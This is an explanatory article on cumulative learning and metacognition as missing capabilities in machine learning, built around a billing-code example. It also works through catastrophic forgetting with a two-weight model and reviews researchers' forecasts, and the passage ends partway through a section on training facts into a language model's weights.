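# Cumulative learning and metacognition as missing capabilities in machine learning

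## What cumulative learning and metacognition mean, and how current systems learn and think

Cumulative learning means using earlier knowledge, concepts and skills to learn new things faster, or to learn things that would otherwise be out of reach. Children use counting to learn addition, and addition to learn multiplication. Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them, as when a reader notices that the last page made no sense and turns back. People depend on both, but AI researchers disagree about how far machine-learning systems have either, and about how much it matters if they do not. The pairing goes back to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he listed both among four missing breakthroughs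 for human-level AI. The other two were real understanding of language and planning over long time scales.

A programming job can illustrate both ideas. On Monday a company asks an AI agent to find out why its billing software makes invoices in Japanese yen a hundred times too small. An agent is a program built around a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code, and this one has never worked on the billing software before. It discovers that the tests run only after someone starts a local database, and that the software divides every amount by a hundred to turn cents into dollars, even though the yen has no cents. On Friday the company asks the agent to add refunds in Kuwaiti dinars, each worth a thousand fils, to the same code.

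### Learning that builds on itself

Continual learning, the more established research field, means learning from a sequence of experiences without losing earlier abilities. Cumulative learning requires this, because a system can't build on what it has forgotten, but a system could also retain a hundred unrelated facts and never use one of them to learn another. On Friday, such an agent would still have the rule "do not divide yen by a hundred", but the rule wouldn't help it with dinars. If the agent had instead drawn the more general lesson on Monday that every currency has its own smallest unit, it could go straight to finding out what the dinar's unit is and where in the code that number belongs.

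The literature does not separate the two terms this clearly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) gives continual learning two objectives, avoiding catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new) and transferring knowledge between tasks. Transfer is forward when old knowledge helps with a new task, and backward when learning a new task improves performance on old ones. By this description, cumulative learning is roughly continual learning that achieves the second objective. Most of the work has gone into the first, though. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes the classical field as centred on forgetting, and *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) observes that methods for preserving old abilities and methods for forward transfer have developed largely separately. The latter paper also points out that with plentiful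 data on the new task, a learner reaches its best performance without help from earlier tasks. Forward transfer should therefore help mainly when time or examples are short.

*Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) gives the most demanding definition, which centres on a process called unification. By default, the learner integrates every new piece of information with what it already has, whether or not the two agree, replacing what was wrong and generalising where it can. This requires two things beyond forward transfer. First, new information should also improve old knowledge. In the running example, the dinar case should lead the learner to replace Monday's repair, a special case for yen, with a table of currencies. Second, the learner has to recognise for itself which old knowledge applies, because nothing marks where one task ends and the next begins. Thórisson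 and colleagues ask whether tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from tennis against Rafael Nadal, and what one should then say about squash. In 2019 they could name only two systems that had explicitly aimed at the full definition and shown evidence of progress, both reasoning architectures from their own research groups. The record is thin partly because the definition requires so much.

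Under a looser definition, learning is cumulative if earlier learning speeds up later learning or makes it possible. Even then, there are several possible explanations for why the agent works faster on Friday. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their state from task to task with agents that start each task afresh, and lists what might help the first group: the transcript of past work, reusable code, familiarity with the procedure, or scientific insight. In the billing case, the agent might simply copy Monday's patch, or save ten minutes because it already knows how to start the database. Knowing how to start the database is a real gain, but it doesn't help the agent understand currencies.

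In cultural accumulation, knowledge improves over generations of learners, with each generation starting from what the last passed on. If Monday's agent left a guide to the billing code and each later agent corrected and extended it, the guide could eventually contain more than any one agent had worked out.

### Monitoring and control

The usual account of metacognition comes from psychology. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, split a cognitive system into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list of words, and the meta-level contains a model of that work. The two levels are connected by monitoring and control. Monitoring updates the model with information about how the work is going. Through control, the meta-level starts an activity at the object-level, lets it continue, or stops it. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Control alone provides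 no information about the work, so a system also needs monitoring to steer itself.

Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. She decides how well she must know each item by the end of her study, allowing for what she expects to forget before the exam. She predicts which items will be hard and plans her time accordingly. While studying, she keeps judging how well she knows the current item. If she falls short of the target, she spends more time on the item or tries another method. Once she judges that she has reached the target, she moves on.

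The stopping rule depends on the accuracy of the judgement behind it. In an earlier experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and the students then recalled 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens therefore treated people's reports about their own minds as distorted data, to be explained like any other behaviour. They also insisted that the distorted reports matter, because a person may act on them. Both points apply to a language model's statements about its own confidence.

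For the agent on Monday, monitoring would mean recognizing that it has not yet found where the factor of a hundred comes from. Control would mean acting on this by opening another file, running another test, or stopping once the cause is clear. On Friday, the same loop would prompt the agent to check whether Monday's findings still hold after a week of other people's edits. Monitoring and control each achieve little without the other. An agent that writes "I am not certain this is right" but submits the change anyway is close to the spy-like mechanism that Nelson and Narens mention, which has information about a system but no influence over it.

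Papers on machine learning use the word more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on large language models (LLMs), found that the term has no settled definition and that researchers often apply it to any reflection on, and revision of, a model's output. One example is a "meta-reasoning" framework in which researchers instruct a model to check a solution, find the faulty step and explain the error. Such checking can be valuable, but because a person told the model to check, the result provides little evidence about whether the model would have detected the need itself. A much stricter definition in the same survey requires observable evidence that a model changes strategy when the constraints of a task change and keeping the old strategy would have made its performance worse. A model that passes such a test has shown something close to the whole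 loop.

### How developers make a language model, and how it runs

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the usual steps.

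The first is pretraining. The weights start at random, and developers run text through the network, often trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. Training adjusts the weights to increase

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of preceding tokens that the model may use, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. In words, the network should give a high probability to each token that really did come next. For the largest commercial models this takes months. It produces broad knowledge of language and the world in a system that merely continues text.

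Post-training turns that system into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the kinds that receive a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.

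After release, the weights normally stay fixed. If the company's programmer tells the agent on Monday that its repair was excellent, the feedback doesn't change them. Transformer's article on continual learning, *Teaching AI to learn*, gives a reason besides cost: if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily corrupt it, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget its original training.

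With fixed weights, the model behaves as a function without memory, which Van Duijn and colleagues write as $f(p) \rightarrow a$. It takes a prompt $p$, returns an answer $a$, and retains nothing from the exchange. Chatbots appear to remember a conversation because the software around them feeds the earlier turns back in with each new message. All this text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Context windows have grown large, and Transformer reports that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro has one of about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. Filling them still takes a lot of computation, which in the standard design grows with the square of the text's length.

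Text in the window can change what the model does without changing its weights. Once the agent has read the file that divides by a hundred, its later output can take that file into account. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model can also add to the window itself. In a chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes input for the next. Early versions relied on worked examples in the prompt, or just on the added sentence "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train models to reason this way. People who speak of a language model "thinking" usually mean these written steps.

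An agent combines a model with ordinary software called a harness. When coding, for example, the model outputs a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context, then the model outputs the next command, and this repeats until the job is finished. The harness can also save files and load them later, and those files are the agent's external memory.

### Three places to keep what Monday taught

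*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning in such agents with an update rule. In general form it reads

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1})$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights, $s_n$ for the lasting state that the harness keeps, and $e_n$ for the experience of the $n$-th interaction. If the weights are fixed, the right-hand side becomes $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. Everything the agent carries from Monday to Friday then has to be in $s$. The contents of Monday's context window are lost unless the harness saves them.

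Within a single session, an agent learns fastest through its context window. It can use a file after reading it once, and combine what it read with everything else in the window. But the window fills up, and its contents are lost when the session ends.

The company or the model's developer could instead train the model further on the record of Monday's work. This would build the knowledge into the weights, so Friday's agent would not have to look it up. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that for most applications such training is too slow to run while a user waits. Low-rank adaptation needs less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares these to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but cannot turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

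External memory sits between the two. Notes survive the session, people can read and correct them, and a harness can change them in seconds. Transformer compares a model that depends on them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison leaves out that notes, unlike knowledge in weights, can be handed directly to another model. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed weights saved rules from past tasks, and the experimenters then gave one model's rules to another. Mistral Large, the weaker of the two, scored 0.289 on single attempts with rules from Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.170 with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also beat its own baseline when using Mistral Large's rules, because the two models had solved different tasks. The saved rules were frozen during these transfers, so the scores measure the reuse of rules,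 not whether having one rule made the next easier to discover.

Notes also help only if they reach the agent's context, so how well the agent writes them limits how well it can learn later. Monday's note about yen is useful on Friday only if something retrieves it for a job that mentions dinars, and a search for "dinar" would miss it. A note headed "currencies differ in their smallest unit" is more likely to be found.

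### Who decides what the system learns and thinks about

Engineers make most of the decisions about how a model's weights are trained. They choose the training text and often its order, with general web pages early and more mathematics and code later. They also pick the tasks for reinforcement learning, define the rewards, and decide when to train again. Bing Liu, a continual learning researcher interviewed by Transformer, complained that even the newest learning architectures depend on people to supply neatly packaged data. He thinks human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary experience, work out which problem it is facing, and retain what it learns without overwriting what it already knew.

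The user decides what the agent works on and what it may see, and can tell it to check its answer or to stop. Within those limits, the model's output determines which file the agent opens next, how long it reasons, when it treats the task as finished, and often what it writes in its notes.

The job of managing thinking can also be split between a model and its harness, the code around it. In tree of thoughts, a method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model proposes several possible next steps in a problem and rates how promising each one is. A conventional search program keeps track of the alternatives, chooses which to pursue and backtracks from dead ends. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model does the monitoring and code written by an engineer does the controlling. According to the textbook, it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the "self-reflecting" in such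 systems. In practice, it is safer to ask what the combination can do and then check which part a given result depends on.

The division of work between engineer and model is also shifting. Early memory systems had models manage their notes without training them to do so. More recent ones, such as AgeMem, use reinforcement learning to train the model to store and retrieve information. The engineer sets the reward, and the model's behaviour determines what it keeps.

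Nobody told Monday's agent that the code would later have to handle dinars. A new employee might have guessed that a company with customers in Japan would soon have customers in other countries, and spent twenty minutes reading the rest of the currency code. For the agent to do the same, its harness would have to permit work beyond the assigned job, and training that scores only that job doesn't encourage such work.

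## Why some researchers call these capabilities necessary, and why others disagree

Few researchers doubt that an agent would be more useful if it built on what it had learned and chose well what to think about. They disagree about where these abilities will come from and how far AI can get without them. Some think developers will have to invent something new. Others think larger models with more text to work from will pick up the abilities or manage with a substitute. How much an AI system needs them depends largely on the goal, since correcting a company's invoices demands less than developing a new theory in physics.

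In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argued that human-level AI would require new inventions. More engineers, more data and bigger computers would not be enough, he wrote, because a faster machine only gets to the wrong answer sooner. He predicted that even if the leading experts pooled their best ideas and had unlimited resources, the system they built would break in the real world. He arrived at his list of missing breakthroughs by asking how it would break. The list is one expert's assessment of AI in 2019, and some of the weaknesses he identified have changed since.

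### What it took to detect two black holes

On 14 September 2015, the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had collided 1.4 billion years earlier. The waves stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion. The LIGO scientists could recognise such a faint signal because they had used general relativity to work out its exact shape in advance.

Russell says the scientists managed this by combining their instrument readings with physics they already knew. Earlier scientists had arrived at that physics by combining their own observations with still older physics, and so on back to Thales of Miletus rubbing amber with wool. Russell contrasts this with what he calls the purely data-driven view of learning, which treats the whole history of science as a single calculation that takes in everything any human being ever saw or heard and produces a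 hypothesis about the readings on LIGO's screens. He says that this cannot be done. He adds that later scientists never had access to the raw experience of dead ones, only to books and papers, so they had to build on what others had written down.

In Russell's account, old knowledge helps with new learning in two ways. First, it helps the learner identify which information is relevant, such as the masses of the black holes for a model of LIGO's signal, or the baseball calendar for a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge. Engineers usually make these choices for a machine-learning system, but a machine that learned by itself would have to make them from its own general knowledge. Second, old knowledge supplies concepts to build on. Newton could start from mass and acceleration because Galileo and others had already developed them. Russell wrote in 2019 that, except in fairly simple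 cases, AI had no effective methods for generating new concepts and using them to expand a store of knowledge.

The history shows that people built LIGO through cumulative learning. It is weaker evidence that cumulative learning is the only way, and Russell does not prove that it is. He says that prior knowledge is the only plausible idea "we have". A bigger problem for the argument is that large language models do not start from raw sensory data. Their training text already covers mass, electrons and general relativity, so they begin with the products of centuries of cumulative learning.

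Russell wrote that a machine that really understood language could bypass tens of thousands of years of learning. He thought a circular problem stood in the way, because reading takes knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. His example was NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University program that read English text on the web from 2010 to 2018. It collected over 120 million beliefs but had confidence in only 3% of them. The rest included the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. In such systems, mistaken beliefs tended to cause mistaken readings, which produced more mistaken beliefs.

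Language models have since become much better at learning from reading. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post, cites scores above 90% for leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score around 70%. These scores show that a program can absorb a great deal of accumulated science without repeating the history that produced it, though they do not establish the "real understanding" that Russell asked for. Since a machine can rely on humanity's cumulative learning for anything already written down, the LIGO argument applies to the machine itself only when it has to go beyond that knowledge.

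### Why AlphaGo's way of thinking was not enough

Russell's argument about metacognition starts with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, in 2016. For each move, AlphaGo performed millions or billions of units of computation. Each unit added one branch to a tree of possible continuations and evaluated the position at the end of it. The program chose which branch to explore next roughly by how much doing so was estimated to improve its final move. Choosing branches this way is a simple kind of control over thinking, and DeepMind's engineers could design it because all the units were alike.

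Russell estimated that Lee probably performed no more than a few thousand units per move, but they were of many kinds. A player like Lee divides the board into smaller contests and considers how they affect one another. He sets goals, such as keeping a group of stones alive, looks for ways to achieve them, and dismisses whole classes of moves because they fail to meet a threat. Russell wrote that nobody knew how to make a machine build on the results of each kind of thinking or divide its time among them.

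However, AlphaGo won the match without flexible management of its thinking, so this ability was evidently not necessary for beating one of the greatest Go players, though it might have saved a lot of computation. Russell answers that Go is a small world. Decisions in ordinary life play out over billions of elementary steps, with an almost unlimited choice at each one, and no agent has enough computing power to think about everything it might do. On this reading, his argument is about how much computation a system needs, and a system with enough computing power to spare can get by with crude control over its thinking.

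Language models have made this argument harder to assess. Within one chain of thought, a model can set a subgoal, try a calculation, check it and give up on the whole approach, in an order that no engineer fixed. Developers got this mix of steps by training on human text and then rewarding correct answers, without the general understanding that Russell found missing. The models may still divide their effort poorly, but the lack of a theory in 2019 was weaker evidence of a barrier than it seemed.

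Russell ranked other capabilities above both of these. He wrote that the "most important step" towards human-level AI was for machines to discover high-level actions. Developers can already train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but he wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful because it makes walking and looking over walls possible. In his interview with getAbstract, he put planning over long time scales first, and an agent needs such actions to do that. His ranking makes discovering actions look more separate from cumulative learning than it is. A robot that discovers an action has learned something it can use in later plans and build on, and Russell expected new concepts and actions to speed up further discovery.

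### Engineers who do the learning

In the running example, the agent found out about yen by itself, but it had learned to program from data and rewards that engineers chose. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) see this reliance on engineers as the main problem. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they write that learning is "outsourced" to human experts. Engineers work out by trial and error how to combine the stages of training, and if a released model's surroundings change too much, experts have to build a new one.

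They contrast this with a toddler who gets a new toy. The child might try it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what else the toy could do. Nobody schedules when the child switches between these ways of learning. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture in which a controller, System M, would make such switches in a machine. The controller would combine the two capabilities by monitoring how learning is going and deciding how to learn next.

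The practical argument for these capabilities is that systems need them to be reliable after release, when they meet situations that differ from their training data. Proponents argue that a larger training set cannot remove this problem because the real world always has more rare cases and keeps changing. Further training on data from the intended use helps, but people have to prepare that data too.

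Their claim that released models learn "essentially nothing" is true of the weights, but it leaves out what a model can pick up from its context or keep in notes. Dependence on engineers is also not always a limitation. A model that developers retrain every few months can keep up with a new version of a popular programming language. It is much less likely to keep up with one company's billing code, which changes every week and which the developers never see. The argument from outsourcing is strongest for local knowledge like this.

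Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that agents have to keep learning because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, a view they call the "big world hypothesis". Whatever an agent believes is therefore an approximation that it has to keep updating. For the same reason, they think relying on synthetic data is a big mistake. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton objects even to the term "continual learning", saying that all learning is continual and that it is strange for a field to need a special word for it.

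Sutton estimates that large language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, a figure better read as a sign of his conviction than as a measurement. He and Javed think the missing capability is both necessary and achievable. They call catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their own algorithm, continual backprop, and they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience.

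The big world hypothesis gives a reason for an agent to keep changing after release. It does not by itself show that the agent's weights have to change, because the agent can also change by revising its notes.

### Experience that cannot be rehearsed

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the most detailed public case for changing a model's weights. The publication Transformer reports that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within the next few years. Some months later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that the problem was important.

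In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel starts with how AI companies train models today. They use reinforcement learning on very large numbers of automatically checked tasks, and hope that the models will develop general problem-solving skill. This works well in programming, because developers can make a thousand copies of a code repository and have a thousand agents try the same task. Patel calls such a domain "grindable". Models need that many attempts because during training they learn about a millionth as much from each example as people do, by his estimate.

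It is easy to check whether a shopping agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents going through the same checkout. Developers can get around that by building a copy of the website, but they cannot copy an election, a court case or a young company. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay events a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. To become good at such work, a system would have to learn a lot from a few real attempts, most of which happen after release.

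Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users. Those sessions show what organisations really want and what mistakes the models tend to make, which he considers the most valuable training information there is. At present, this information does little to improve the models. He compares the current practice to giving a brilliant graduate student more and more case studies but never an internship.

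He thinks notes and long contexts are not enough, for two reasons. First, a record that grows with every user and task becomes too large to use. Second, people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. A complete log of Monday's session contains everything the agent found out about yen, but the lesson that currencies differ in their smallest unit is much shorter and more useful.

The second reason bears directly on cumulative learning, but one objection is that the agent could write the lesson down, since a one-line note also compresses it. The disagreement is then about which knowledge can be put into words. A rule about currencies can be, but a lawyer's sense of when a witness is about to give way may not be. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that learning in context probably recombines concepts a model already has, while changes to the weights could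 form new ones. If so, notes would be enough to handle Friday's dinars, but perhaps not to develop a new branch of physics.

### The case for scale and long contexts

Patel sets out the opposing view fairly before he criticises it. On that view, models do need an enormous number of examples in training, but developers only have to train a model once for it to be used in billions of sessions. Users care about how fast a model learns within a session, which has been improving. The weights might never need to change if the context window could hold enough. For example, employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary, and an agent might learn as much by keeping all six months of work in its context window.

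Current windows are too small for this if the agent keeps everything. Six months is about 130 working days. A window of two million tokens, the size *Transformer* gives for Gemini 1.5 Pro, would allow about 15,000 tokens a day, or roughly a fifth of a novel. All the files the agent reads and the test results it gets back would have to fit into that. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, which trains an agent to work on a subtask separately and then keep only a short summary. This makes the active context about ten times smaller, which would raise the daily allowance to the equivalent of nearly two novels. Longer windows and better search through stored files would raise it further.

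The post compares such workarounds to aeroplanes, which get lift without flapping their wings. An agent that remembers through files may likewise need nothing that resembles human memory. The post also expresses doubt that files will be enough, because finding the right item among millions of tokens is hard. Still, the comparison points to a real weakness in arguments from human learning, which is that a machine doesn't necessarily have to change its weights just because people learn by changing their brains.

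Supporters of scale also point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in natural language processing were solved once companies trained much larger models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects the same for continual learning, which he calls the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that draws in clever people who would do better to keep scaling. Russell himself provides some evidence for this view. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he says that the 2020 edition of his textbook already described the basic technology of large language models. It also included text written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose output nobody then expected to be true. He says that if he revised the book now, he would first write that the models had grown.

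The record is a good reason to distrust claims that a task is impossible for language models, but it is a less reliable guide to learning after release. Many of the barriers that fell involved knowledge and skills already written down, or tasks that a computer could check and repeat. More training on public text will not teach a model what happened last week inside one company. Supporters of scale rely on the context window for that, but Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explaining that a model may perform worse on long contexts if its developers trained it on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits that he may be reading too much into it. Developers could train on longer contexts, but this would cost more.

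The public debate is mostly about learning and involves metacognition indirectly. Companies hope that training on hard tasks will teach models to keep making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model that could do this would have to notice when it was stuck and change course. If the training works, it will produce at least this part of metacognition without a separate method.

### Forecasts, and what would count as solving the problem

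In August 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which reports both remarks, also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Douglas and Amodei may know of results that outsiders do not, but they also work for a company that benefits when people expect fast progress.

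The most discussed candidate at the time was Nested Learning, which Google researchers published in November 2025. Some parts of the network update quickly and others slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. Lead author Ali Behrouz said it might be enough for continual learning, but he doubted it. Continual learning researcher Bing Liu told Transformer that it was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". The published tests did not measure whether the system could learn new skills in real-world settings.

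Whether Douglas's forecast came true depends on what he meant by "satisfying", and he gave no test for it. If he meant a leading model that keeps learning in its weights after release, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found none in 2026. Patel's essay from the same year still describes learning on the job as the next breakthrough. Both appeared during the forecast period, so they cannot settle the outcome. If saved notes count, agents with fixed weights were already improving from task to task in 2026, as the experiments in *Learning on the Job* showed. Few people would say this solves the problem, though, because the agents' notes could improve while the models using them did not change.

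A company might also solve the problem and not release the solution. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. A laboratory could therefore find a way to change weights safely enough for its own use but keep giving users models with fixed weights for some time.

### Necessary for what?

Neither capability seems necessary in its full form for useful work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted by Transformer, argues that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually and stayed at about their present level. Programming is the usual example, although Russell disputes it. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast from February of that year, he pointed to studies suggesting that the apparent gains might disappear once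 the time programmers spend checking and fixing the code is counted. Models that monitored their own work better would reduce that time. But a company can still profit from an unreliable assistant if a person can catch its mistakes cheaply enough.

Human-level generality is a harder case because people disagree about what it includes. If it includes learning an unfamiliar job as a new employee would, learning from experience is necessary by definition, and the only open question is how to achieve it. The hardest tests would be the jobs on Patel's list, where an agent gets few attempts and slow feedback. Robots may face even harder tests. Shibhansh Dohare, who researches continual and reinforcement learning, told Transformer that a robot could encounter vastly more kinds of situations than a text-only system.

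Russell's expectations seem to have changed during 2026. In February he still held that several major breakthroughs were missing. He said in the podcast that a person can learn from four or five examples what an AI system might need four or five billion to learn, and that scaling had only allowed the industry to pretend such limits did not exist. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a reposted news report, quotes him as saying he had "never really bought into this scaling argument". By late 2026, he expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*.

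The two positions are compatible. Russell has long warned that a breakthrough can come overnight, as when Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day of Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. A short forecast could mean that he expects the missing capabilities soon, or that he no longer thinks they are necessary. As evidence, he cited results. He said an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics in a few days. He told NDTV, in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, that AI systems were "already better mathematicians than all the math professors".

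If his account is right, a machine can go beyond what people have written down, at least in mathematics. This weakens the objection, repeated by Dupoux and colleagues, that language models cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with the world. But mathematics suits present methods unusually well. A system can attempt a proof as many times as needed, and a computer can check many of the results. People had also already stated the problems and decided which were important. LIGO's scientists, by contrast, had to know what was worth looking for and then wait for two black holes to collide.

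Russell's arguments are strongest when the goal is discovery without human direction. A system with no one to pick its problems or prepare its data would have to decide what to investigate and use its earlier findings to help with later ones. A count of solved problems cannot show whether earlier findings are helping. The 400 solutions would be evidence of cumulative learning if the first hundred had made the next hundred easier, but the model might have solved each problem separately and been the same at the end as at the beginning.

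## Keeping new knowledge without losing the old

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network stores everything it learns in the same weights, so training that changes a weight for one task also changes it for every other task. It can happen in a model with only two weights.

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

The model takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Task A is a single example in which the input (1, 1) should produce the output 2. Training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Because the two inputs are equal, the weights rise together and stop at (1, 1).

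In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the output should be 3. The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the output, and training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. With weights (3, 1), the model gets task B right, but on task A it now returns 4 instead of 2.

Weights of (3, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training on task B's example alone does not lower the second weight, but training on both examples arrives at (3, −1), because no other pair of weights fits both without error. Mixing old examples into new training is called replay, or rehearsal.

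*Beyond Static Models* rates replay as the most direct remedy for forgetting, but also the one that needs the most storage. Replay raises privacy problems if the old examples are sensitive. It also gets harder as a model gains experience. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out that the model has to rehearse more and more old material, including material from several rounds of training. People who adapt someone else's model often can't get the original training data.

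James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a method that does without old examples in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) ties each weight to its old value as if with a spring, and uses stiffer springs for weights that mattered more to the old task. Training on task B then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2$$

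where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the error on task B, $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the springs. $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters to task A. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in its weights. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found 200 training images enough for a stable estimate in its experiments.

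In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally to task A, so $F_1 = F_2 = 1$. With half the squared error as the measure of error and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The first weight settles at 2, halfway between 1 and 3, and the second stays at 1. The model then returns 3 on task A and 2 on task B, an error of 1 on each. The two errors add up to 2 whatever the strength $\lambda$, so increasing $\lambda$ reduces the error on task A but raises the error on task B by the same amount.

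EWC misses the perfect solution because it uses only the diagonal of the matrix. For task A, only the sum of the two weights matters, so the model could safely raise one by 2 while lowering the other by 2. The full matrix records this connection, and using it would make the penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, which is zero at (3, −1). But the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) adds that the original paper derived the penalty for only two tasks, and that other researchers have questioned its use for more.

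Developers can also avoid the conflict by freezing the old weights and adding new ones for each task. *Beyond Static Models* calls this isolation and warns that it can weaken transfer between tasks. Weaker transfer is a serious drawback for cumulative learning.

### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it gets worse at learning new tasks, even if it remembers the old ones. Suppose the two-weight model had an extra step, common in neural networks, that turns negative outputs into zero, and earlier training had left its weights at (−1, −1). Its output on task B would be zero. Changing either weight slightly would still give zero, which gives no indication of which way to move the weights. They would stay where they are, and the model would never learn task B.

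Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks eventually learned no better than shallow networks. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a small fraction of the network's least useful units. Each replacement gets random incoming weights, so it can respond to something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't change the network's output at first.

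Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, and Javed hope to cure catastrophic forgetting with this algorithm, but the published version mainly addresses lost plasticity. It keeps some units ready to learn and avoids replacing useful ones, but later training can still change the useful units' weights.

In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace both failures to the same process. They calculate how learning one token changes a model's prediction of another. Some updates conflict directly with an old prediction, while others weaken it gradually. Over longer periods, updates also change the shared internal structure through which later training acts, weakening each new training signal. The two failures can still need different remedies, since replaying task A's example would not revive a dead unit.

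### Writing facts into a language model

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested about the simplest kind of continual learning for a language model. The researchers invented twenty facts, one of which was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained them one after another into Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights. Then they asked it about the first nineteen. The model had to use each fact as well as repeat it, for example by working out that a zorvathine container could not hold liquid nitrogen.

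The model scored much higher when the training examples were varied. When the team trained the model on each fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, it answered 1% of the questions correctly after training on the last fact. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, it scored 3% with repetition and 37% with varied examples.

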